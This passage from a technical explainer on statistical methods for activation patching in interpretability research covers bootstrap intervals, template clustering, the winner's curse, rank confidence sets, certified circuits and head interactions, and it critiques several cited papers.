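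If the dataset is fixed, you can solve the formula for the smallest gap the test can reliably detect. For 50 prompts and uncorrelated effects, this is 0.056, nearly three times the gap between A and B. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of limit with a negative result. It found no reliable evidence that circuits identified using common or rare words worked better on words of the same kind, but the test had 80% power only for accuracy advantages of at least 0.013–0.026, depending on the model.

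A non-significant gap doesn't show that two heads have equal effects. To claim that, the researcher must choose a margin in advance, say 0.03, and show that the whole interval for the gap falls between −0.03 and 0.03. None of the three intervals in the table falls within that range. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this kind to compare versions of a model.

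### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by computer, without the formula for the standard error. Miller considers it unnecessary for a simple mean over many independent questions, but it's useful for more complicated estimates. One of these is the ratio of the means recommended earlier, because both of those means vary from sample to sample. The procedure needs no new model runs:

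1. Make a table with one row per prompt pair, containing A's effect in logits, B's effect in logits and the clean-corrupted gap.
2. Draw n rows at random with replacement, so that some rows appear more than once and others not at all. Keep each row whole.
3. Average each column, then subtract B's mean from A's and divide by the mean clean-corrupted gap. Record the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
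5. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give a 95% interval for the gap in relative effect, and the standard deviation of the results is its standard error.

Resampling whole rows makes the bootstrap paired. Resampling A's effects and B's effects separately would remove the correlation between them and estimate the uncertainty as if r were 0, whatever its actual value. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing benchmark results, likewise uses a table with one row per test item.

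The share of resamples in which A leads can make the evidence for a gap look stronger than it is. In the uncorrelated example, A would lead in about 84% of resamples. If the two heads had exactly equal effects, about a third of datasets would still produce a result at least that lopsided in one direction or the other.

Another mistake is to divide the bootstrap standard deviation by the square root of the number of resamples. The standard deviation is already the standard error of the gap, so dividing it makes the interval too narrow. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad et al., 2025) uses an interval of this form, with 10 resamples, to filter out unreliable connections in a circuit. As a measure of sampling uncertainty, that interval is about three times too narrow, and with 10,000 resamples it would be 100 times too narrow.

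Their filter improved one of their two measures of circuit quality in most of the cases they tested. It addresses a real problem. Across 10 samples of IOI data, 9.1% of the connections in GPT-2 small scored positive in some samples and negative in others, so even the direction of their effect is uncertain.

### When prompts share a template

The calculations so far assume independent prompts. Datasets built from a few templates, like the IOI one, break this assumption. Two prompts from the same template differ only in the words that fill its slots, so the gap between A and B is likely to be similar on both.

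The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the variance in the A−B differences that lies between templates rather than within them. With n prompts and m prompts per template, the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision is:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Suppose the researcher has 200 prompts from 10 templates, and ρ is 0.3. With 20 prompts per template, the denominator is 6.7, so the 200 prompts give about as much information as 30 independent ones. If A and B are otherwise uncorrelated, treating all 200 as independent gives a standard error of 0.010, which makes a gap of 0.02 just significant. The correct standard error is 0.026, which is larger than the gap.

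| Prompts | Templates | Prompts per template | Effective number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 200 | 33 |
| 200 | 50 | 4 | 105 |
| 200 | 200 | 1 | 200 |

Generating ten times as many prompts from the same 10 templates barely increases the effective number of independent prompts, while spreading the original 200 over 50 templates more than triples it. With 10 templates and ρ = 0.3, the effective number cannot exceed about 33, however many prompts the researcher generates.

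The value of 0.3 is invented, and a researcher has to estimate ρ from the data. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error about three times larger on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they take many measurements from each animal. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* recommends reporting the number of independent samples separately from the number of observations.

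The remedy is to resample whole templates. In step 2 of the bootstrap, the program draws 10 templates with replacement and takes all 20 rows from each. If it draws a template twice, it includes that template's rows twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* similarly resamples whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of each question together.

With only ten templates, the bootstrap interval will tend to be somewhat too narrow. If each template has the same number of prompts, a simple check is to average the A−B differences within each template and calculate a standard error from the 10 averages. With a sample of 10, the 95% interval should extend 2.26 standard errors either side of the mean instead of 1.96.

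Resampling by template suits a claim about the task in general, because it treats the 10 templates as a sample of the many the researcher could have written. If the claim is only about those 10 templates, the researcher can resample prompts within each template instead. The interval will usually be narrower, but it won't apply to other templates. Prompts can also share something other than a template. For example, if one clean prompt appears in several pairs with different corruptions, those pairs should be resampled together.

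### How much patching results vary in practice

The most detailed study of this variation is by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (ICML 2026). They scored edges, the connections between components, rather than whole heads. Patching a head changes everything it sends to later layers at once, so its effect could vary less or more than the effects of its individual edges.

The experiments used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than. The metric was the logit difference for the first two tasks and a difference in probabilities for greater-than.

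The spread quoted earlier for exact patching in GPT-2 small comes from the first experiment, where the standard deviation was often close to half the mean (a coefficient of variation of about 0.5). For attribution patching, the coefficient was often above 1. The main text describes the exact patching scores as IOI results, but the plot it refers to is captioned as greater-than, and the IOI plot is in the appendix. Anyone using 0.5 in a sample-size calculation should check which task and metric it came from.

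If the coefficient of variation is 0.5, the mean over 50 independent prompts has a standard error of about 7% of its size. A coefficient of 1 doubles that to 14%, and getting back to 7% would take 200 prompts. So although the approximation takes little compute per prompt, it needs more prompts for the same relative precision, and it also has the systematic errors described earlier.

The second experiment tested whether whole circuits were stable. The researchers drew 100 bootstrap datasets and ran the full circuit-finding procedure on each, using a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps between the two prompts. The mean Jaccard index across all pairs of circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of 20 edges each would have about 14 edges in common at that value.

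That figure averages eight combinations of model and task, which differ widely:

| Model | IOI | Subject-verb agreement | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 1.00 | not listed |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The perfect score seems to come from a circuit with only one edge, which makes agreement easy. Without it, the average falls to 0.50.

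Circuits from newly generated datasets (mean overlap 0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799) overlapped more than those from bootstrap datasets. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. I would be cautious about comparing the bootstrap results with those from new datasets, since bootstrap datasets should vary about as much as new datasets of the same size from the same source. The circuits also differed in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The bootstrap and new datasets may have differed in size or content.

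Changing the method's settings often mattered more than changing the data. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the researchers compared circuits from seven configurations with the most typical of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.071 on IOI and 0.086 on greater-than, but 0.531 on subject-verb agreement. They also corrupted prompts with Gaussian noise at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5, and the circuits changed with the strength. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2.

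Low overlap doesn't prove that the model uses different mechanisms. The greater-than circuit with an overlap of 0.086 disagreed with the full model on 20% of prompts, compared with 19% for the typical circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that repeating circuit discovery on data of the same kind produced circuits with different edges that worked about equally well. A circuit-finding method has to set a cutoff, and small changes in score can move edges across it.

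Some of the instability also comes from the scoring method. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits one template at a time. A scoring method that follows each activation more closely as the input changes gave overlaps at least as high as the older method's, and often higher.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap datasets, along with the variation in the circuit's error. They also recommend justifying the settings, testing alternatives and varying the corruption. They tentatively suggest a minimum mean Jaccard index of 0.8 for a stable circuit. Only one of their own eight bootstrap results, for a one-edge circuit, reaches that minimum.

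The Jaccard index doesn't show which of two heads has the larger effect. In the invented example, heads A, B and C would be the top three in almost every resample, giving a Jaccard index of 1, while A and B kept changing places. Supporting a claim about their order requires the interval for the gap between their effects.

### A near-tie across five trained models

When two heads nearly tie, it matters what the error bar measures, as an example from particle physics shows. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer with 16 attention heads that identifies jets (sprays of particles) produced by top quarks. They trained it five times with different random seeds. In every model, they set each head's output to zero in turn (zero ablation) and measured the average drop in logit difference over 5,000 top-quark jets.

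The two most important heads were L0H1, with a mean drop of 1.491 ± 0.051, and L1H3, with 1.469 ± 0.054. The ± figures are standard deviations across the five trained models. They measure how much the result varies between training runs, so they would not shrink to zero even with millions of jets.

Whether L0H1 matters more than L1H3 in one particular model is a different question, and the uncertainty in the answer comes from the choice of jets. Other figures in the paper imply a gap of about 0.014 in a single model, but the paper gives no error bar for it. Estimating that uncertainty would require the paired calculation from earlier, with jets in place of prompts. The researchers did bootstrap over jets when they measured the influence of one head on another.

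For a claim about training in general, the sample size is five trained models. The published standard deviations aren't enough to test that claim, because the correlation between the two heads' effects across models isn't reported. Depending on that correlation, the standard error of the 0.022 gap could be from 0.001 to 0.047. If the two effects vary independently, the standard error is 0.033, and detecting a true gap of 0.022 with 80% power would take about 90 trained models.

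The five separate differences and a clear statement of which head led in each model would narrow this down. The paper describes the ranking as consistent across all five seeds, but also mentions that the order of the top six heads varies. Even a consistent ranking would need explaining, because heads in the same layer are interchangeable at the start of training, when their weights are random. There is no obvious reason for the most important one to be number 1 every time. To compare heads across seeds, a researcher would normally have to match them by what they do rather than by their number.

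## Comparing many heads at once and choosing a stable set

The calculations so far treat A and B as two heads the researcher picked before seeing any results. More often, the researcher patches all 144 heads and compares A and B because they scored highest. A head can score highest because its true effect is large or because of luck with these 50 prompts. Picking the top scorers therefore tends to select heads whose effects were overestimated.

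### Why the top score is too high

Suppose A, B and C had the same true effect, with independent errors. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.014. The largest of three such errors averages 0.85 standard errors above zero, and the middle one averages zero. Noise alone would therefore put the top-ranked head about 0.012 above the second on average, and would inflate the top-ranked head's estimate by the same amount. The top-ranked head would lead by 0.02 or more in about 19% of datasets, so A's lead is not unusual for heads with identical effects.

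The inflation grows with the number of heads that could plausibly score highest. With ten equal heads, it would be 0.022. The other 141 heads in the invented example score too low to win, so they don't add to it. Correlation between the heads reduces the inflation, because an error that raises all three scores equally doesn't change their order. With a correlation of 0.8, the inflation falls from 0.012 to about 0.005.

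Economists call this the winner's curse. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018), in *Inference on Winners*, studied it in settings such as a trial of several treatments, where the best performer tends to do worse in the follow-up. Ordinary confidence intervals are also unreliable for the winner. If all the options are equally good and their errors are independent, a 95% interval around the winner contains its true effect 93% of the time with three options, 78% with ten and 28% with fifty.

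They describe several corrected intervals. Here are two of them for head A, assuming independent errors:

| Interval for A's effect | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.172 | 0.228 |
| Conditional | 0.158 | 0.228 |
| Projection, over all 144 heads | 0.150 | 0.250 |

The conditional interval accounts for A being selected only if its estimate exceeded B's 0.18. It treats A's estimate as a draw from a normal distribution cut off below 0.18, and contains the true effects that could plausibly have produced 0.20. The corrected estimate is 0.198, so the correction is small here. But the interval becomes too wide to be useful when the two estimates are very close. If B had scored 0.199, the lower end of A's interval would drop to about −0.54.

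The projection interval is wide enough that the intervals for all 144 heads contain the true effects in 95% of datasets, so the guarantee holds whichever head ranks first. Andrews and colleagues also combine the two methods, using a projection interval to limit the width of the conditional interval. In their simulations, this hybrid was typically shorter than either.

A simpler remedy is to choose the top head using half of the prompts and estimate its effect on the other half. Andrews and colleagues object that this wastes data, since the choice and the estimate each use only half. The loss matters a lot in a medical trial but little in patching, where a researcher can usually generate another 50 prompts, so I would use the split.

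All these methods estimate the effect of whichever head came first. Whether it really is the most important head is a separate question.

### Correcting for many comparisons

The 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. If every head had the same effect, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 515 false differences on average. Even with three equal heads, the chance of at least one false difference is about 12%.

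A familywise correction limits the chance of making any false claim. The simplest is Bonferroni, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 10,296 pairs, a gap then has to exceed 4.57 standard errors instead of 1.96, which is 0.091 for uncorrelated heads as variable as A and B.

Holm's method also controls the familywise error rate but detects more differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m (where m is the number of tests), the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

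False-discovery corrections allow some false claims but limit their expected share of all claims made. The usual one, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with a threshold of 0.05 × i/m. It finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, then counts that one and all smaller ones as significant.

The two approaches can disagree about A and B. The table assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the heads and counts only the three pairs among them.

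| Pair | Gap | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.03 | 0.0008 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
| A and B | 0.02 | 0.0253 | 0.0250 | 0.0333 |
| B and C | 0.01 | 0.264 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The gap between A and B is significant without correction and after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but it narrowly misses significance after Holm's. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, which suits a first screen for heads that have any effect, where a few false positives do little harm. A claim about the order of particular heads needs a method that controls the familywise error rate, such as Holm's, because one false difference can make the claim wrong.

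Counting only three pairs may also understate the number of tests. If A, B and C were chosen using the same 50 prompts, the safe count is 10,296.

### Confidence sets for ranks

A more direct approach gives each head a range of ranks that the data allow. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, developed it to compare neighbourhoods by economic mobility and countries by school test results. Applied to heads, it works like this:

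1. For every pair of heads, calculate the gap between their mean effects and its paired standard error.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of prompts and recalculate every gap. Measure how far each one has moved from its original value, in standard errors, and record the largest movement.
3. Repeat this many times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values, c. Give every gap an interval of ±c standard errors.
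4. For each head, count the heads that are clearly above it and the heads that are clearly below it, meaning that the interval for the gap excludes zero.
5. The head's possible ranks run from (number above + 1) to (total number of heads − number below).

The intervals are all correct at once in about 95% of datasets, so the rank sets are too. Mogstad and colleagues point out that a ranking method must guard against getting the direction of a difference wrong as well as against false differences, and these intervals guard against both.

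Suppose the effects are uncorrelated and all 144 heads are in the comparison. The Bonferroni value of 4.57 is a slightly cautious substitute for c, and it requires a gap of 0.091 to separate two heads. No head is clearly above head A. B and C are only 0.02 and 0.03 below A, so their order relative to it is uncertain. The other 141 heads are at least 0.15 below A, which is enough if their effects are no more variable than A's. A's possible ranks therefore run from 0 + 1 = 1 to 144 − 141 = 3. B and C have the same possible ranks, because C leads the other 141 heads by at least 0.12.

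Now suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the researcher chose the three heads in advance. With only three heads, c is about 2.34, and a gap of 0.021 is enough to rank one head above another. Only A and C are that far apart, so A could rank first or second, C second or third, and B anywhere. If the comparison had included all 144 heads, the required gap would have been 0.041, and each of the three could again have had any rank from 1 to 3.

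Mogstad and colleagues showed that bootstrapping the ranks directly, instead of using the intervals, fails near ties when there are more than two items to rank. This method recalculates the ranks in each bootstrap sample and reports the middle 95%. If ten heads have equal effects, all ten are joint first. But a head that scored badly on the original prompts will rarely come first in a resample, so its reported range will often exclude its true rank. As the number of tied items grows, the chance that the range includes the true rank tends to zero.

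*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) implements the valid method in software. It requires only the estimates and their covariance matrix, which records how the errors vary together. The guarantee is approximate and relies on a large sample, and 50 prompts is not many for 144 heads.

They also describe a method for ranking political parties in an opinion poll that is valid at any sample size. A researcher could apply it to attention heads by counting each prompt as a vote for the head with the largest effect. The method compares two heads' votes as if they were coin flips, then applies Holm's correction. The resulting ranking reflects how often each head has the largest effect, so it can differ from a ranking by mean effect.

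### Showing that heads are tied

When A, B and C could each have any rank from 1 to 3, the data do not determine their order. As with a single non-significant gap, this does not establish that they are tied.

Evidence of a tie requires an equivalence test, here with the same margin of 0.03 as before. It combines two tests, one that must reject gaps of 0.03 or more in A's favour and one that must reject gaps that large in B's favour. Running both at the 5% level amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −0.03 and 0.03.

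The 90% interval for the gap between A and B runs from −0.013 to 0.053 if their effects are uncorrelated, and from 0.005 to 0.035 if the correlation is 0.8. Neither interval lies entirely inside the margin, so the researcher can't conclude that A and B are equivalent. If their true effects were equal and uncorrelated, the researcher would need about 190 prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

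We can claim that all three heads are equivalent only if every pair passes the equivalence test. Because a single failure blocks the claim, these tests need no further correction for multiple comparisons. A correction is necessary when searching all 10,296 pairs for some that pass. Two heads chosen because their scores were close will look more alike than they are, so the test should use different prompts from those used to choose them.

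### Where to put the cutoff

Many papers report the top k heads as a set. With k = 2, the set in the invented example is A and B, although B leads C by only 0.01. If the true effects equalled the estimates and the heads were uncorrelated, C would outscore B in about 31% of new datasets of 50 prompts. In most of those, the set would change to A and C. The Jaccard index between the two sets is 1/3, so a small change in score looks like a large disagreement about the mechanism.

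With k = 3, the set would almost never change, because C is at least 0.12 above the fourth head. A cutoff is safest in a wide gap like this one, and the researcher should report the size of the gap with its interval. Using a minimum score instead of a fixed number of heads doesn't avoid the problem, because a minimum of 0.175 would also separate B from C.

Mogstad and colleagues found a similar problem in a Seattle housing experiment that helped low-income families move to "high-opportunity" neighbourhoods, defined as the top third by estimated economic mobility. They showed that a neighbourhood could qualify through statistical error alone.

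As an alternative, they construct a set that contains the true top k with 95% confidence. It keeps every candidate that the data cannot exclude from the top k, so it often has more than k members. In one of their examples, the set for the top two of five areas contained four areas. For the top two heads in the invented example, it would contain A, B and C.

### Selecting heads by repeated subsampling

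Another way to find a stable set is stability selection, a statistical method that checks which heads keep being selected when the prompts change. Each run draws half of the prompts at random and picks the top k heads, and this is repeated perhaps 1,000 times. A head's inclusion frequency is the share of runs that selected it. If the prompts share templates, each run should draw whole templates rather than individual prompts.

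This costs almost nothing. The program patches every head once on every prompt and saves the effects, so each new subsample only requires new averages. In the invented example, with uncorrelated effects, the frequencies would be about:

| Head | Top 2 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 100% |
| B | 70% | 100% |
| C | 33% | 100% |

If the researcher keeps heads with a frequency above 90%, the top-2 rule yields only A and the top-3 rule yields all three. The frequencies show that the top-2 cutoff is unstable, which the researcher could not see from a single ranking.

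An inclusion frequency is not the probability that a head truly belongs in the top k, because every subsample comes from the same 50 prompts. If A's effect happens to be larger on those prompts than on prompts in general, it will also be larger in most of the subsamples.

### Certified Circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, ICML 2026) turns subsampling into a method with a formal guarantee. The method works with any procedure that takes a set of prompts and returns a circuit, including one that returns the top k heads.

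1. Delete each prompt at random with probability p_del, independently of the others.
2. Run the circuit-finding procedure on the remaining prompts and note which components it selects.
3. Repeat many times (1,000 in their experiments), counting each run as a vote for or against each component.
4. Label a component "in" if its true share of votes is above a threshold τ, "out" if the share against it is above τ, and "abstain" otherwise.

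The true share is unknown, so step 4 uses a statistical test. The test uses an initial batch of runs to choose a provisional label for each component and a fresh batch to check it, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of components. If the evidence is too weak, the label is "abstain". The final circuit contains only the components labelled "in".

The guarantee covers a limited number of edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt. Suppose someone makes r edits. In a share p_del^r of runs, the random deletions remove all the affected prompts, so the edits make no difference. At worst, the edits reverse the vote in every other run. A component with more than τ of the votes therefore keeps more than τ − (1 − p_del^r), which is still a majority if p_del^r is at least 1.5 − τ. Solving for r gives the certified radius, the largest number of edits covered:

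r = floor(log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del)

With τ = 0.9 and p_del = 0.9, this is log 0.6 / log 0.9 = 4.85, which rounds down to 4 edits. All four edited prompts are absent from 66% of runs, so the edits can affect at most 34%. A component with more than 90% of the votes therefore keeps more than 56%. A fifth edit lowers the guaranteed share to 49%, so the component could lose its majority.

The theorem in the paper states that a component's label stays the same after the edits, but the proof shows only the slightly weaker result that the majority stays the same. A component that fell from 91% to 57% would keep its majority, but its label would change to "abstain".

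A larger radius requires deleting more prompts. With 50 prompts and p_del = 0.9, each run ranks the heads on about five prompts, far too few to order A, B and C reliably.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, using 100 prompts per task to find the circuits. The method builds on a form of attribution patching, which scored 32,491 connections. They then ran the model with only the circuit's connections and measured its accuracy on new prompts, some of the same kind and some with added distractions. IOI-Hard is a version of IOI with longer prompts.

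| Test prompts | Task | Accuracy, ordinary circuit | Accuracy, certified circuit | Connections kept, ordinary | Connections kept, certified | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind | IOI | 100% | 100% | 30% | 12.9% | 9 |
| Same kind | IOI-Hard | 100% | 100% | 20% | 12.5% | 42 |
| Same kind | Greater-than | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1.0% | 50 |
| With distractions | IOI | 99% | 100% | 80% | 48.7% | 8 |
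| With distractions | IOI-Hard | 85% | 91% | 30% | 29.7% | 42 |
| With distractions | Greater-than | 100% | 100% | 4% | 0.8% | 59 |

The certified circuits matched or beat the ordinary ones with fewer connections, though the reduction was negligible on IOI-Hard with distractions. For each row, the researchers tried nine combinations of τ and p_del and reported the one with the highest accuracy, breaking ties in favour of the smaller circuit. This selection introduces another winner's curse, which probably exaggerates the reductions somewhat.

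The largest radii also look less impressive because each run used so few prompts. All the radii of 42 or more come from p_del = 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt out of 100. About 37% of runs would have no prompts at all. If those runs counted as votes against every component, no component could reach the required 85–95%, so the program must use some other rule for them, and that rule supplies more than a third of the votes.

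The paper's evidence that repeated runs agree comes from image models. Over 40 repetitions with different random deletions, the certified circuits had an average overlap of 0.973. All 40 used the same images, so the result shows that 1,000 runs are enough to make the votes stable, but not that a new set of images or prompts would give the same circuit.

Stability also doesn't guarantee causal accuracy. A procedure that returned the same three heads for any set of prompts would be stable but would reveal nothing about the model. Attribution patching ranks L4H11 far too low on IOI, and if it does so on most subsets of the prompts, certification will exclude L4H11 from the top 20. A poorly chosen corruption can also produce a stable error.

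The guarantee doesn't extend to a new template either, because switching templates replaces every prompt, which is far more than four edits. An "abstain" result is not evidence that a head is unimportant, because a top-1 rule will abstain on both A and B if they alternate in first place. Stable sets can also omit backup heads, which matter only when other heads fail.

### A spectral method for consistent rankings

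Subsampling makes an existing ranking method more stable, whereas *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the method with Spectral Circuit Analysis. This ranks heads without corrupted prompts, so its results can't depend on the choice of corruption. The aim is a ranking that stays the same however someone words the task.

The method starts with 100 examples of a task, each written in five different ways. For each wording, it computes the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, then averages over the five wordings to reduce the effect of any particular one. For each layer's attention heads, a singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these gradients. A head's score is how consistently the layer's gradients point the same way across examples, multiplied by the head's share of the main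 directions. Because the score is based on weight gradients, it doesn't estimate a patching effect.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the method's top ten heads all belonged to the known 26-head circuit, as did attribution patching's. It did worse than attribution patching further down the ranking. Its average precision, which measures how near the top the 26 heads appear, was 0.694, compared with 0.86–0.89 for versions of attribution patching and about 0.18 for a random order. The method ranked Name Mover Heads especially high but tended to miss Induction and Duplicate Token Heads.

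Across twelve tasks in GPT-2 small, patching the method's top heads generally had about as much effect as patching the top heads from attribution patching, though it had somewhat less effect on three tasks. In Pythia-160M, the effect was similar on six tasks and smaller on three. Two more tasks could not be used for comparison because the clean-corrupted gap was so small that dividing by it produced extreme values for every method.

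The paper's evidence for consistency is weaker. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of wordings per example from 2 to 15, with three random seeds for each setting. Average precision stayed between 0.651 and 0.677, but rankings with the same average precision can put different heads first. The share of the top ten that belonged to the circuit also fell from 97% with two wordings to 87% with fifteen, although more wordings should reduce noise. This share averaged 93% with five wordings, the setting they adopted, so getting a top ten made up entirely of circuit heads was slightly lucky.

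They chose five wordings partly because that setting placed the most circuit heads in the top 26, though only one more than two wordings did (16 instead of 15). They also acknowledge that the choice of wordings can affect the result, so the method replaces one design decision with another.

To test the method directly, two people could independently write prompts for the same task, then compare the resulting rankings head by head, with ordinary patching as a baseline. Until the method passes such a test, it is more useful for suggesting heads to patch than for deciding whether head A ranks above head B.

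## Testing whether tied heads work together or separately

Suppose the researcher noises heads A and B one at a time and finds the same effects as under denoising, 0.20 and 0.18. At least three mechanisms would produce those two numbers. To tell them apart, the researcher has to patch both heads in one run and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects:

interaction = joint effect − effect of A − effect of B

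| Mechanism | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B contribute separately | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0 |
| B works only through A | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Each covers for the other | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.75 | +0.37 |

If the heads contribute separately, the loss from noising both equals the sum of the losses from noising each alone. If B works only through A, it is in an earlier layer and affects the answer by changing A's input. Noising A overwrites its output and blocks B's only route to the answer, so noising B as well adds no further loss. If each head compensates for the other, noising one causes little loss, and noising both causes far more than the sum of the individual losses. Real pairs can fall between these cases. For example, an interaction of −0.09 would fit a head B that sends half of its effect through A.

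Interactions this large are much easier to detect than the gap between the two heads' effects. If the three effects each have a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts and vary independently, the interaction has a standard error of 0.024 with 50 prompts. Both −0.18 and +0.37 are more than seven standard errors from zero, while the gap of 0.02 is one standard error from zero. The researcher may therefore learn how A and B are related long before learning which has the larger effect.

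Two components can also have a large effect together even when each has almost no effect alone. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) describes two rows of feed-forward weights in DNABERT-2, a transformer trained on DNA sequences. When the rows were ablated separately, the two increases in the model's loss summed to less than 0.03, but ablating both at once raised the loss by 2.04.

The ratio of the interaction to the expected sum is hard to interpret when that sum is small. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) reports this ratio for attention heads and MLP units in several medical language models. The largest ratio, 0.68, came from an interaction of 0.122 and an expected sum of 0.180. The one clearly separated interaction, −1.806, had a ratio of −0.24. The researchers based their only conclusion on that unnormalised value and did not interpret the smaller interactions, which they measured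 only once.

They described the −1.806 interaction as redundancy because the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. But two components that can replace each other give a positive interaction under ablation, as in the last row of the table. Other papers use "redundancy" for that case, so readers have to check the sign and the patching direction.

### AND gates, OR gates and chains

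Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why noising and denoising can find different components. In an AND gate, a later component responds only if components A and B are both clean, while in an OR gate it responds if at least one of them is. The output is 1 if the later component responds and 0 if it does not.

Noising starts with both heads clean. In an AND gate, corrupting either head stops the response, so each has an effect of 1. Corrupting both also has an effect of 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Denoising starts with both heads corrupted. Restoring one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. Restoring both has an effect of 1, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. An OR gate gives an interaction of +1 under noising and −1 under denoising.

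| Structure | Noising: A, B, both | Interaction | Denoising: A, B, both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0 |
| AND gate | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | +1 |
| OR gate | 0, 0, 1 | +1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| Chain: B feeds A | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| Chain: A also needs another clean input | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |

AND and OR gates both produce ties by construction. If several heads tie with large effects under noising and almost none under denoising, an AND gate is a good first guess. The reverse pattern suggests an OR gate. In a real model, the interactions between heads measured by noising and denoising will not be exact opposites, because the rest of the network is clean during noising and corrupted during denoising.

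Heimersheim and Nanda describe a later head A that depends on an earlier head B as a typical AND structure, but such a chain can behave differently under denoising. A's saved clean output already includes the influence of a clean B, so restoring A alone is enough to recover the behavior. If A reads only from B, restoring B alone is also enough.

In one example, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to predict "Prize". Noising either component breaks the prediction, so noising shows the same effect for both. Denoising the neuron alone restores the prediction, but denoising the head alone does not, because the neuron still lacks a clean "Peace". The neuron has the larger denoising effect because it comes later in the chain, but the head is just as necessary.

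Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third gate, the ADDER, for separate contributions. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. To check the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one had little effect.

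OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, and AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. That fits the idea that heads with the same function can replace one another. However, the labels depend on where each method sets its cutoff. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER connections will look like AND gates. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both circuits the same number of connections. When only a few heads are tied, patching them jointly avoids the need for a cutoff.

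### One head and the rest of the model

Vaidvanathan and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a single head and everything that bypasses it. The bypass consists of the residual stream from earlier layers and the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. The calculation uses the logit difference (LD) from four runs:

1. In the clean run, the head and its bypass are both clean.
2. In the corrupted run, both are corrupted.
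3. In the denoised run, the head is clean and the bypass is corrupted.
4. In the noised run, the head is corrupted and the bypass is clean.

The denoising effect is LD denoised − LD corrupted, and the noising effect is LD clean − LD noised. The difference between these effects is the head's interaction with the rest of the model:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

interaction = LD clean − LD denoised − LD noised + LD corrupted

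In the earlier example explaining relative effects, these values were 3.0 (clean), −1.8 (denoised), 2.4 (noised) and −3.0 (corrupted). The denoising effect is 1.2 logits and the noising effect is 0.6, so the interaction is −0.6. A negative interaction means the head matters less when the rest of the model is clean, and a positive one means it matters more.

These equations hold by definition. Vaidvanathan and colleagues add an account of when the interaction will be large. Suppose the output is the square of a number z in the residual stream, and that z is 0 in the corrupted run. A clean head adds 1 to z and a clean bypass adds 2, so z is 3 in the clean run. Denoising the head raises the output from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. Noising it lowers the output from 9 to 4, an effect of 5, so the interaction is 4. If the output were 2z instead, the head's effect would be 2 in both directions and the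 interaction would be zero.

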